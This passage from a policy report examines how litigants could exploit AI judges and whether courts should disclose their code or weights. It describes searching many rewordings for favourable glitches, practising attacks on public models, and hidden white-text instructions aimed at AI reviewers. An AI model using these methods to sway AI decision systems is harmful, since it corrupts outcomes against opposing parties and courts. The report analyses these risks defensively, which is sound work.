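Suppose each variant a litigant tries has a 0.1% chance of hitting a glitch that wins the case. The chance that at least one works is about 1% after ten tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰), about 63% after 1,000, and about 95% after 3,000.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, so that one variant's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. But real variants resemble each other. If tables trigger the glitch and the script only swaps synonyms, a million tries will fail. A script that learns from near misses, however, can do better than these figures.

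Glitches may also vary in size. Suppose the judge gives each claim an internal score, the claim wins if its score passes a threshold, and irrelevant wording shifts the score randomly along a bell curve. The best of 10 independent variants will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Even a cap of ten test runs would therefore leave litigants nearly half the gain they could get from a thousand.

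The table shows the chance that at least one version of a claim wins, given how far the claim falls short of the winning threshold with average wording.

| Shortfall, in standard deviations | One version | 10 versions | 100 versions | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

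A standard deviation here measures how much the score varies with wording alone. If wording barely affects the score, a weak claim will be many standard deviations short, and no realistic search will find a wording that wins. The same claim may be only one or two short if wording affects the score a lot.

Both sides can search for wording that favors them. If wording affects both sides' chances equally and both search equally hard, their average gains cancel out. If one side tries 1,000 versions and the other 10, the first gains an average lead of about 1.7 standard deviations. Searching is most harmful when only one side has the resources to do it. A deserving party can also use trial runs to discover that a glitch would make it lose, and reword its case in time.

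The table also holds only if a version that wins in testing wins again after filing, and language models aren't always that consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Each question set out the facts and both sides' arguments and asked who should win. The models sometimes named different winners when given exactly the same question again, even on the settings that should make their answers most repeatable.

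Random variation in the judge's answers is unfair to the parties, but it also makes the judge harder to exploit, because the version of a filing that scored best in testing may only have been lucky. If half the variance in scores comes from randomness between runs, the best of 1,000 versions will on average keep only half of its apparent lead when the litigant files it. A careful litigant would rerun the leading versions several times before choosing. A judge is easiest to exploit when it always gives the same answer to the same text but changes its answer when the wording changes slightly.

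### How far irrelevant changes move a verdict

Volokh could only guess at how strongly wording would affect an AI judge. Researchers have since measured this effect, mostly on short case summaries rather than full case files.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who argues that language models' legal judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing". Arbel and Hoffman, who favour courts' use of the models, got more stable answers on a different task. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models to predict it from the rest of the text. The models were right 88% of the time, and different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer.

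However, a search can succeed even if a judge is only slightly unstable. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on only 3% of 2,000 rephrasings of a case. Those 60 versions favor the side that normally loses, and a litigant who tries 100 of the 2,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Even at 1%, the chance is about 64%. So a judge can be consistent enough for parties who file once without searching and still be easy to exploit. An institution that reports "97% agreement" across paraphrased cases has not shown that its judge can withstand a search.

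*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on argument order. The study used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Then 20 set-ups of the same or other models, some with more time to reason than others, decided who should win.

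In a follow-up test, Suttle and Lillis swapped only the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. The small GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, while the large commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had rates of 11% to 18%.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affects the models' answers beyond their ordinary instability. This seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more reasoning allowed, it changed its answer 18% of the time when the order was reversed, but it gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it decided the same cases without any arguments. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On its lower reasoning setting, it changed its answer in 11% of reversals and departed from its usual answer in 11% of runs without arguments. If two runs each depart from the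 usual answer 11% of the time, they can disagree up to about 20% of the time, so chance alone might explain the changes.

Litigants usually can't choose who goes first, because the claimant does. They have more control over the quality of their advocacy, which also mattered. Suttle and Lillis assigned the sides at random, yet the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, typically beat the weakest, GPT-4o, much more often than the merits would explain. Across all 20 set-ups, the better advocate in the most lopsided pairing won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. For the large commercial models, the range was 66% to 79%.

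Some of this is appropriate, because a judge should respond to better arguments. To see how much was due to content, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The gap narrowed in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant in any set-up. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that presentation accounted for much of the gap. A litigant can benefit from better presentation without any access to the judge, by drafting with a better model.

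There is less evidence on irrelevant facts. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a researcher named Chen describes asking models how to classify a tomato and finding that an added sentence such as "Red is the best color in the world" influenced the answer. This is close to the "magic words" that worried Volokh, though a sentence about red might distract a model more in a question about tomatoes than in a construction dispute.

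*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave five models an employment discrimination case and varied only the prestige of the defendant company. The models awarded between 1.6 and 3.0 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with about 3 times in a human benchmark. An expert witness's university made little difference. The study used only ten runs per prompt, and the awards were erratic, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Litigants can choose how prestigious to make the defendant sound.

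An AI judge can be insensitive to wording and still be a bad judge. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested how language models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal language. Some gave the same answer to almost every question regardless of the scenario, and the paper compared them to stopped clocks. Nobody can exploit such a judge by rewording a submission, because nothing in the submission affects the result. Even the better models' answers correlated only moderately with those of ordinary people.

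### Comparison with human judges

Human judges have done worse than language models in several experiments on irrelevant influences. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment presented an appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The human judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran couldn't get GPT-4o to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

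*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found much the same on a larger scale. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored considerations of justice, and their decisions varied far less than the humans' did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also described in a 2026 lecture a test in which AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

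These results weaken the consistency argument for keeping human judges, and they suggest that appeals to sympathy may work less well on an AI judge. The institution can partly undo this, though, because the models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir told them to consider sympathy for the litigants. An AI judge's prompts therefore partly determine which appeals will work on it.

But the experiments compare average behaviour under influences the researchers chose in advance, while a litigant looks for the worst case among influences nobody has thought of. GPT-4o was not swayed by a sympathetic defendant, but it might still be swayed by a table of dates. Human judges, however consistent they are, are also protected because nobody can try a thousand versions of a brief on them before filing. A judge who would change her ruling on 10% of rephrasings but reads only one may therefore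 be safer than a program that would change its ruling on 1% but can be tested on as many as the litigant likes.

### The Resolution Simulator

The Resolution Simulator, which involves no human arbitrator, is the nearest thing to test access for the AI Arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced it in March 2026 and said that it uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator".

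The March announcement described the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* as launched, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* also dates the launch to March. But the product page, as it stood in August 2026, gave August as the launch date. It is unclear whether the simulator opened on schedule. The page lists commercial and construction disputes argued on documents alone, and excludes international disputes and those between insurers and healthcare providers. It offers a demonstration on request. Neither the page nor the association's one-page overview, *Resolution Simulator* (2026), gives a price or a limit on runs.

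The user uploads both sides' materials and corrects the software's summaries and list of issues. The software then produces an issue-by-issue analysis with citations to the record, followed by the simulated decision. The association recommends the product for testing strategies and says parties can use it before, during or outside a binding arbitration.

Simulating the AI judge is useful for honest preparation. A subcontractor who learns from a simulation that the claim will fail can save the $2,500 filing fee and the other side's time. A party who suspects the judge is biased can also test for it.

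The analysis is more useful than the decision to a litigant looking for a glitch. The simulator shows users the kind of analysis for a practice case that parties never see in a real one. If the two products really share their reasoning, the association is selling access to reasoning it otherwise keeps confidential.

The search is harder here than in the roofing example. The user has to review the issues and summaries in each run, so a thousand runs would take a lot of work unless someone automated the review. Ten runs are realistic, but they would find a 0.1% glitch only about 1% of the time. The software also summarises the submissions before it analyses them, which may remove the layout or exact phrasing that a glitch depends on. Even if the simulated decision favours the user, a human arbitrator must still approve the real one.

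The claimant also has to guess what the other side will argue. Wolters Kluwer points out that a simulation based on one party's materials may reinforce that party's story. A respondent is better placed because the claimant submits first in the AI Arbitrator's process. The respondent could upload the claimant's actual submission and test different answers during the ten business days it has to reply.

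The price of a run will also matter. If a run has a 0.1% chance of finding a glitch worth $60,000, it is worth $60 on average, and a dishonest litigant will keep searching as long as the money and effort spent on each run come to less than $60. The chance that the arbitrator catches the error lowers that value, and a larger claim raises it in proportion, so a price that deters a subcontractor may not deter a developer with $20 million at stake.

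Wolters Kluwer contrasts the simulator with SCC Express, a service of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's arbitration institute. If both parties agree to take part, a human expert gives them a non-binding assessment within 21 days. Wolters Kluwer worries that a richer party could use simulated decisions to press the other into a bad settlement. Repeated runs would make this worse, because a party could run the simulator 20 times and show its opponent only the decision that favours it most. The opponent wouldn't know about the other 19. SCC Express avoids this because both sides receive the same single assessment.

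### What the weights add

Litigants who have the weights can run unlimited trials in private and learn more from each one. They can measure how the model's internal calculations respond to a change in wording, even when the verdict stays the same. Zingg and colleagues reviewed the research and report that such attacks are highly effective and can do better than the best attacks made without the weights. The 63% figure for a thousand blind tries may therefore be far too low for a skilled litigant with the weights.

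An institution can keep its own weights secret, but it can't stop litigants from practising on other models. Zingg and colleagues note that attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others, even unrelated ones. In the best-known measurements, from 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to develop attacks that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Among closed models, the attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, and more often still on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Those models are long out of date, and getting a chatbot to break its rules is a different task from swaying a verdict. Still, the rates vary so widely that a litigant can't know in advance whether a weakness will carry over. Nobody seems to have measured how often such attacks carry over to AI judges.

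Searching a public model could help a litigant even if few of its glitches also work on the secret judge. Suppose a litigant who tries 1,000 variants on the public model has a 63% chance of finding a glitch, and one glitch in five also works on the secret judge. The litigant would then win about 13% of the time. A party who files without searching would hit the glitch 0.1% of the time.

Practice on the wrong model can also mislead. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract when a better offer came along and the other side would receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. The systems were advising a party, and a judge's instructions would differ. But a litigant who practiced on one of these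 two models for a hearing before the other could badly misjudge which arguments need work.

It therefore matters whether litigants know which model the judge uses. If the AI Arbitrator does run on OpenAI's models, a litigant could rent a model similar to its main component, though without the association's prompts and reference documents. Weaknesses probably carry over more often between systems that share a model. But Chen warns that the same commercial model may answer the same question differently within a few months, so a phrase that exploits a weakness may stop working.

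### Exploits without publication

Gambling machine makers have long kept their code secret from players, but players have found flaws in it anyway. Volokh gives casinos as an example of how regulators audit software for backdoors, and cites two WIRED reports that show what audits can miss.

The first, by Kevin Poulsen in 2014, is about John Kane, a video poker player. Over long hours of play, Kane came across a sequence of ordinary button presses that made a popular machine pay out an old win again at higher stakes. He and a friend won hundreds of thousands of dollars before a casino became suspicious. They never saw the code, but they had what this report calls test access, which a casino has to give to everyone who walks in.

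In the second, from 2017, Brendan Koerner describes a gang based in St Petersburg. Russia had outlawed most gambling in 2009, and its casinos sold off their slot machines cheaply. The gang apparently obtained one and studied its software in private. It learned enough to predict when machines of the same type would pay out, and sent people to play them in casinos abroad. Those casinos had kept their own machines secure, but the gang didn't need access to them because it had an identical one. The casinos also couldn't fix the flaw quickly, because it was in the design of machines already on their floors.

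Even if an institution keeps its AI judge secret, litigants can look for exploits in any other copy they obtain. A former contractor may keep the weights, an intruder may steal them, or the vendor may sell the same system to another court with looser security. A commercial simulator that reasons the same way as the judge also serves as a kind of copy, though its operator can see who uses it.

Some people attempt an exploit without any testing. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that it had found 17 research papers, by authors at 14 institutions, with instructions hidden in white text or tiny type that told any AI reviewer to recommend the paper. The authors couldn't know which model, if any, would read their paper, but adding a line took almost no effort. At least one defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Nikkei Asia counted attempts, so its report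 doesn't show how often the instructions worked.

Zingg and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text where another person's model will read it. An AI judge is unusually exposed because it has to read what the parties file, including exhibits hundreds of pages long. Unlike the subcontractor's table of dates, hidden text at least looks dishonest once somebody finds it.

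Frequent litigants can also learn from their own cases. A large insurer or contractor could prepare half its submissions with one template and half with another, then compare the results. By the usual statistical standards, about 400 cases with each template would give it a good chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 60%. It would need no code, weights or trial runs, and choosing a template would break no rule. A homeowner with a single dispute can't do this, so keeping an AI judge secret favours the parties who appear before it most often.

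## Weighing detection against exploitation

An institution deciding whether to publish its AI judge's source code has to estimate whether inspectors or dishonest litigants would gain more. Security engineers have argued over the same question about ciphers since the nineteenth century, and later about software. Their answers only partly apply to an AI judge.

### A cipher has a key and an AI judge does not

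In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should have to stay hidden. Modern encryption follows this advice. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of RSA, an encryption method that anyone may study and that experts have attacked vigorously since its invention. Each user hides only a private key. If someone steals the key, the user makes a new one, and the method is as strong as before.

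An AI judge has no short secret of this kind. A dishonest litigant wants to know how the judge responds to each possible wording, and nearly all of that information is in the weights. If they leak, the institution has to switch to a different model to restore its protection, because it can't just change a few digits.

A follower of Kerckhoffs might reply that no court should use a judge that is safe only while it stays secret. This is a fair criticism of current models. But engineers can insist on open ciphers because strong ciphers exist. Swire points out that if mathematicians learned to break RSA, hiding the method would become worthwhile again, because no fundamentally strong method would be left. AI judges are already in that position, because nobody yet knows how to build a language model that ignores irrelevant wording altogether. Kerckhoffs's advice is still useful for planning, since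 an institution should know what it will do if its weights leak.

### Who would look for flaws, and who would report them

Supporters of open source software often quote Eric Raymond's 1998 claim that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, answers that a program's safety depends on the scrutiny it actually gets rather than what it might get. Testing is boring, and volunteers mostly fix the failures that irritate them.

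An AI judge should attract more scrutiny than most programs, because somebody is unhappy with every decision it makes. Anderson also observes that hostile testers find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. In the early 1990s, students in Germany worked hard to break Sky's television encryption because they could no longer watch *Star Trek* legally. A contractor who has just lost $60,000 has a stronger reason to look for flaws than those students had.

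A software user whose program keeps crashing wants the maker to fix it, but a litigant who finds a phrase that wins cases wants it to keep working. The opponent would report the phrase but doesn't recognize it, because the statement of claim looks ordinary. Public scrutiny should therefore produce many reports of glitches that hurt the people searching for them, such as a bias against tenants without lawyers, and few reports of glitches that help them.

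A lack of reported flaws is not good evidence that a secret judge is secure. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry studied the processors that protect the PINs of cash machine users. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. According to Anderson, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson proved that under standard assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof starts from a model of how software gets more reliable with testing, in which the chance that flaw *i* remains undiscovered after *t* hours of random testing is e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is larger for flaws that show up more often. Testers therefore tend to find common flaws early and rare ones late. In a large program with many flaws, the failure rate after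 long testing is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Roughly, 10,000 hours of testing produce a program that runs for 10,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose the maker closes the system, so that every flaw takes λ times as long to find. If the testers had already finished working on an open version, the attacker would face a failure rate of only *K*/(λ*t*), and secrecy would help. But if the testers also had to work on the closed version, they found only as many flaws in *t* hours as they would have found in *t*/λ hours on an open one. The rate is then *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), which is *K*/*t* again.

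With λ = 5, for example, 10,000 hours of closed testing remove only the flaws that 2,000 hours of open testing would have removed. An attacker would need about 2,000 hours to find one of the remaining flaws in the open system and about 10,000 in the closed one.

The result assumes that there are enough flaws for the statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people come across them at random, and that someone fixes each flaw as soon as anyone finds it. Anderson does not conclude that openness makes no difference in practice. He compares the theorem to one in economics that says all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and economists use the theorem to find out why.

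The risk of backdoors favours openness, because secrecy slows down the people looking for a backdoor but not the person who planted it. Publishing code helps much more than publishing weights, since inspectors have done poorly at finding backdoors in weights.

Glitches fit the theorem better, but most of the departures from it favour the litigant. The most important departure occurs when flaws are numerous and individually rare. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker uses. A language model that reads free text can respond oddly to an enormous number of phrasings, so an AI judge is probably more like this system than like a well-tested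 program with a few dozen bugs.

Institutions are also slow to fix flaws they know about. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame.

The formula *K*/*t* describes a system that people have tested for a long time. An institution that replaces its underlying model every few months discards part of what the testers learned each time, so its system never reaches that stage.

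### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, which is right when a disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, which is right in the opposite case. Some disclosures help both sides, and some help neither because the information is already public.

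An AI judge's source code is better made public, because publishing it mainly helps people find backdoors, while the weights are better kept secret for now, because releasing them would mainly help people exploit glitches. Publishing the prompts and training data would help both groups. The statutes and precedents that the judge applies are already public.

Swire attributes the difference between the slogans to how often an attacker can try. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first intruder, but less well if intruders can come back, learn from each attempt, and tell others where the pit is. Attackers can do this with firewalls and mass-market software, so hiding their design achieves little. Swire compares hackers to video game players, who post walkthroughs within days of a game's release.

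In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Dave Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. A centrally run AI judge without test access is such a program. Litigants can try a phrase on the AI Arbitrator itself only by filing and paying for a real case, and most have only one. Publishing the weights would let attackers make cheap, repeated attempts, as they already can against mass-market software.

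Frequent litigants get many attempts, and their law firms share experience much as game players do. Adam Shostack warns in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that defenders find it hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that underestimating it leads to bad decisions. Swire agreed in the comments. A court that publishes its decisions with full reasons may underestimate how much frequent litigants learn from them.

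Swire makes an exception for surveillance because a hidden camera can film intruders without their noticing, unlike a pit, which they discover by falling in. An institution that publishes its AI judge can therefore still gain from hiding how it monitors submissions for exploits.

Swire warns that organisations that face no market test, especially government agencies, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for the public. Openness can also make them more accountable in ways unrelated to security. A court persuaded by the security case for secrecy should remember that secrecy also protects the court from embarrassment.

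### Whether anyone can repair the judge

Anderson's two sides balance only if flaws get fixed once someone finds them. Zingg and colleagues argue that with language models they often don't, and that openness therefore now favours attackers. Programmers usually patch ordinary software by changing a few lines. Developers can train a model a little further or try to make it unlearn a behaviour, but these methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. To be certain the flaw was gone, they would have to retrain the model from scratch, which costs too much to do after every discovery.

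Even a good repair doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Zingg and colleagues add that finding a flaw now depends mainly on how much computing someone will pay for, and an attacker who profits directly may pay more.

The argument about old copies is much weaker for a centrally run judge. Zingg and colleagues are thinking of people who want harmful answers from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon, and an old copy will supply those for as long as it runs. But a litigant wants a decision from the court's own system. Once the court replaces that system, the old copy can't award anyone $60,000, although litigants can still practice on it if the new model is similar.

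Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, whereas a fix for an open model works only for users who choose to install it. A court that publishes its model's weights but runs the only copy whose rulings count has the same advantage as the host of a closed model.

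Central control also makes it easier to keep a known flaw quiet until someone has fixed it. Makers of mass-market software have to tell millions of users about a patch, and Swire notes that hackers will hear of it too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, found that attacks spread faster and further after full public disclosure than after limited disclosure. A court has only its own installation to repair, so it can fix the flaw before announcing it. The court should still announce the flaw, because people who lost cases because of an exploit need to know.

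Zingg and colleagues' point about the difficulty of repair still holds. A court can switch to another model quickly if it keeps a tested spare, but the spare will have glitches too. If the court also publishes the spare's weights, litigants can start searching for those glitches the same day. Replacing the judge everywhere at once also doesn't reopen the cases it has already decided.

Nobody can take back published weights, so an institution in doubt should publish in stages. This matters less for a court than for a general-purpose developer, because a court can make its published weights mostly obsolete by switching to a different model.

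### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Legal scholars and computer scientists dispute the idea that secrecy offers protection while hindering only inspectors. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describe automated decisions as a series of moves and countermoves. An institution measures a convenient proxy for what it cares about, people change their behaviour to score better, and the institution adjusts. On this view, anyone who writes a disclosure rule without considering how people will react will misjudge its effects.

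Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that institutions exaggerate the danger of gaming. They say disclosure leads to harmful gaming only when the thing measured is loosely connected to what should decide the case, people can easily change it, and the change produces a wrong decision.

Their conditions distinguish well between the features of the roofing case. The law requires a signed change order, and the subcontractor can't produce one without forgery, so the court can safely reveal that the judge checks for it. A table of dates meets all three conditions for gaming. Cofone and Strandburg's criticism works better against a court that refuses to publish its rules or prompts than against one that withholds weights, because nobody can list in advance the irrelevant features that the weights respond to.

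Secrecy can also make the institution's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that expects applicants to inflate their scores and raises its standard to compensate. Suppose the lender wants borrowers with a true score of at least 650, knows that anyone can add 50 points, and sets the bar at 700. If it announces the bar, borrowers with true scores of 650 or more reach it. If it keeps the bar secret and they guess 690, those below 690 inflate their scores only to 690, and those between 690 and 700 do nothing. The guess was only 10 points too low, but the lender refuses every borrower with a true score between 650 and 700, all of whom it wanted.

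Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of opacity." They measured it on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, using a lending rule designed to withstand gaming. When simulated applicants had to infer the rule from a few past decisions, the lender's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than when they knew the rule. The gap was still about 4 points after 4,096 examples. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were rejected but would have been approved if the rule had been public. Applicants with few connections on the site did worst because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

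Keeping the rule secret can also reduce the lender's errors, since applicants' wrong guesses about the rule sometimes cancel them. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases errors when the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the rule's error rate under full openness.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar result for a rule that changes over time. People who can't see the current version respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the institution can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if people could see the current version, or more, where γ measures how slowly people forget. If each version counts for 90% as much as the one after it, that factor is ten. The result assumes that the institution learns the right answer after every decision, which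 courts seldom do. The worst case may also be rare.

These results apply to an AI judge only if, like the lender, it sets its standard for everyone on the assumption that people will game it. There is no evidence that current AI judges do this. But a court that noticed many exploited cases and told its AI judge to be more suspicious of claimants would create this problem. Honest claimants would then have to guess what would satisfy the judge, and those with experienced lawyers would guess more accurately.

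*Bayesian Strategic Classification (2024)* models a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure, in which an institution can improve its accuracy by releasing some true information about its rule, enough for qualified people to pass but not enough for unqualified people to imitate them. For a court, this would mean explaining which evidence the AI judge looks for without letting people run unlimited tests on it.

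### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the considerations combine. Suppose an AI judge has a 1% chance each year of containing a backdoor that someone will use unless an inspector finds it first, and that its use would cause $500 million in losses. Inspectors find the backdoor in time in 20% of cases if the institution keeps the judge's code secret, and in 60% if it publishes the code. Publication then saves an average of $2 million a year (1% × $500 million × 40%).

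Publication also lets more litigants find glitches. Suppose they exploit glitches in 100 cases a year while the code is secret and 1,000 after publication, and each exploited case costs $20,000. The extra 900 cases cost $18 million if nobody repairs the glitches all year. If the institution repairs them after *T* days, the extra cases cost $18 million × *T*/365. This equals the $2 million saving when *T* is about 41 days. If the institution can repair the judge faster than that, it should publish.

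The table changes one input at a time. The original value is in brackets.

| Input | Lower value | Break-even | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a backdoor (1%) | 0.1% | 4 days | 5% | 203 days |
| Cost if someone uses it ($500m) | $100m | 8 days | $2bn | 162 days |
| Detection while secret (20%) | 0% | 61 days | 50% | 10 days |
| Detection after publication (60%) | 25% | 5 days | 90% | 71 days |
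| Exploited cases a year while secret (100) | 0 | 37 days | 500 | 73 days |
| Exploited cases a year after publication (1,000) | 300 | 183 days | 10,000 | under 4 days |
| Cost of each exploited case ($20,000) | $2,000 | over a year | $60,000 | 14 days |

For a judge built on a language model, the assumed detection rate after publication is probably the most optimistic input. If publishing the weights raises detection only from 20% to 25%, the institution has five days to make repairs. Publishing only the source code may look much better. If it raises detection to 40% but adds only 10 exploited cases a year, it saves $1 million and costs at most $200,000, so the institution should publish the code however slowly it makes repairs. An institution should calculate this separately for each part it might release.

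The 41 days are an allowance for the whole year. If litigants find four glitches one after another, the institution has about 10 days for each. The count starts when somebody first exploits the glitch, so it includes the time the institution takes to notice, which may be most of the total.

The example so far assumes that repairs take equally long whether or not the judge is secret. Secrecy probably lengthens them, because fewer honest outsiders are looking and each exploit leaves fewer traces. If a glitch in the secret judge survives for a full year, it costs $2 million, and the break-even repair time for the published judge rises to 73 days. If secrecy makes every repair take ten times as long, the delay exactly cancels the tenfold difference in exploited cases. This is Anderson's balance again, and publication is then better by the $2 million it saves on backdoors.

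A tenfold delay is quite possible. Suppose the judge decides 100,000 cases a year, about half of them for the claimant, and the institution watches only the overall win rate. A thousand undeserved wins a year would raise that rate by one percentage point, which would be detectable by a common statistical standard (two standard errors) after about 10,000 cases, or roughly five weeks. A hundred undeserved wins a year would raise it by a tenth of a point, which would take about a million cases, or ten years, to detect. A real institution would also receive complaints and tips, but a small exploit that goes unnoticed can still do more total damage than a large one that is caught.

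The sum treats a 1% chance of losing $500 million the same as losing $5 million every year. A court may reasonably care more about the rare disaster, since the public might never trust it again after learning that someone had been selling verdicts. That would favour publishing, but only material in which inspectors can find backdoors.

### Cheap flaw-finding by AI

In 2026, AI tools made it much easier to search software for flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier and David Lie (Schneier on Security, April 2026), discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code anyone can read. The model also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model.

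Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had not reported how often the model raised false alarms. They also expected the model to do worse on specialised software that differs from its training material, unless the user supplied expert knowledge. An AI judge's code is specialised in this way, but it is much shorter than a browser's, and models have improved since April.

These tools partly solve the problem that few volunteers will read a court's code. But an institution can also run them on code it keeps secret, which reduces what publication adds. If an honest institution's own AI review raises detection from 20% to 50% without publication, the break-even time in the example falls from 41 days to 10. If the vendor is dishonest, private review helps only if someone outside the vendor runs the tools.

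AI tools also help litigants write more varied submissions and learn faster from near misses. If these tools raised the number of exploited cases after publication from 1,000 to 3,000, the original 41 days would fall to about 13.

An institution can run the same search before it puts the judge into use, and fix what it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, conclude from simple models that when both sides invest more in finding software flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. As a rough illustration, suppose each side independently has the same chance *q* of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). With 100 flaws, the attacker has on average about one usable flaw when *q* is 1%, 25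 when it is 50%, and one again when it is 99%.

Source code may soon reach the later stage, because it is finite and AI tools can read all of it many times. The weights could stay in the earlier stage for a long time, because it is far harder to check a language model's responses to every possible submission, and repairs are less dependable. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise found no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence in computer security, and listed 44 effects.

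Defenders also need to be able to use AI tools when something goes wrong. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse a break-in to its systems, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead. A court that relies on AI tools to repair its AI judge within a few weeks should check beforehand that the tools' safeguards won't block test attacks on the judge.

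## What the law requires to be disclosed

The law may settle part of this choice before an institution makes any estimates. A public body may have to release documents, including code, to anyone who asks under a freedom of information law. A criminal court has to let defendants challenge the evidence against them, and this can include challenging the software that produced it. A private arbitration provider's duties to the parties come mostly from its rules and contracts. In the European Union, the AI Act, a law on the safety of AI systems, adds duties for both public and private providers.

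Freedom of information laws often exclude courts. The US federal act, for example, covers executive agencies but not courts, so the same program could be subject to requests when a benefits office uses it but not when a court does.

### The BOSCO case

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Applicants apply through an electricity company, which enters their details into a government program called BOSCO. The program checks the details against official records and returns one of three results: the applicant qualifies, doesn't qualify, or can't be checked. It gives no reasons when an applicant doesn't qualify. BOSCO is an AI judge in the broad sense because it decides entitlements, but it applies fixed rules written by people, not rules learned from data.

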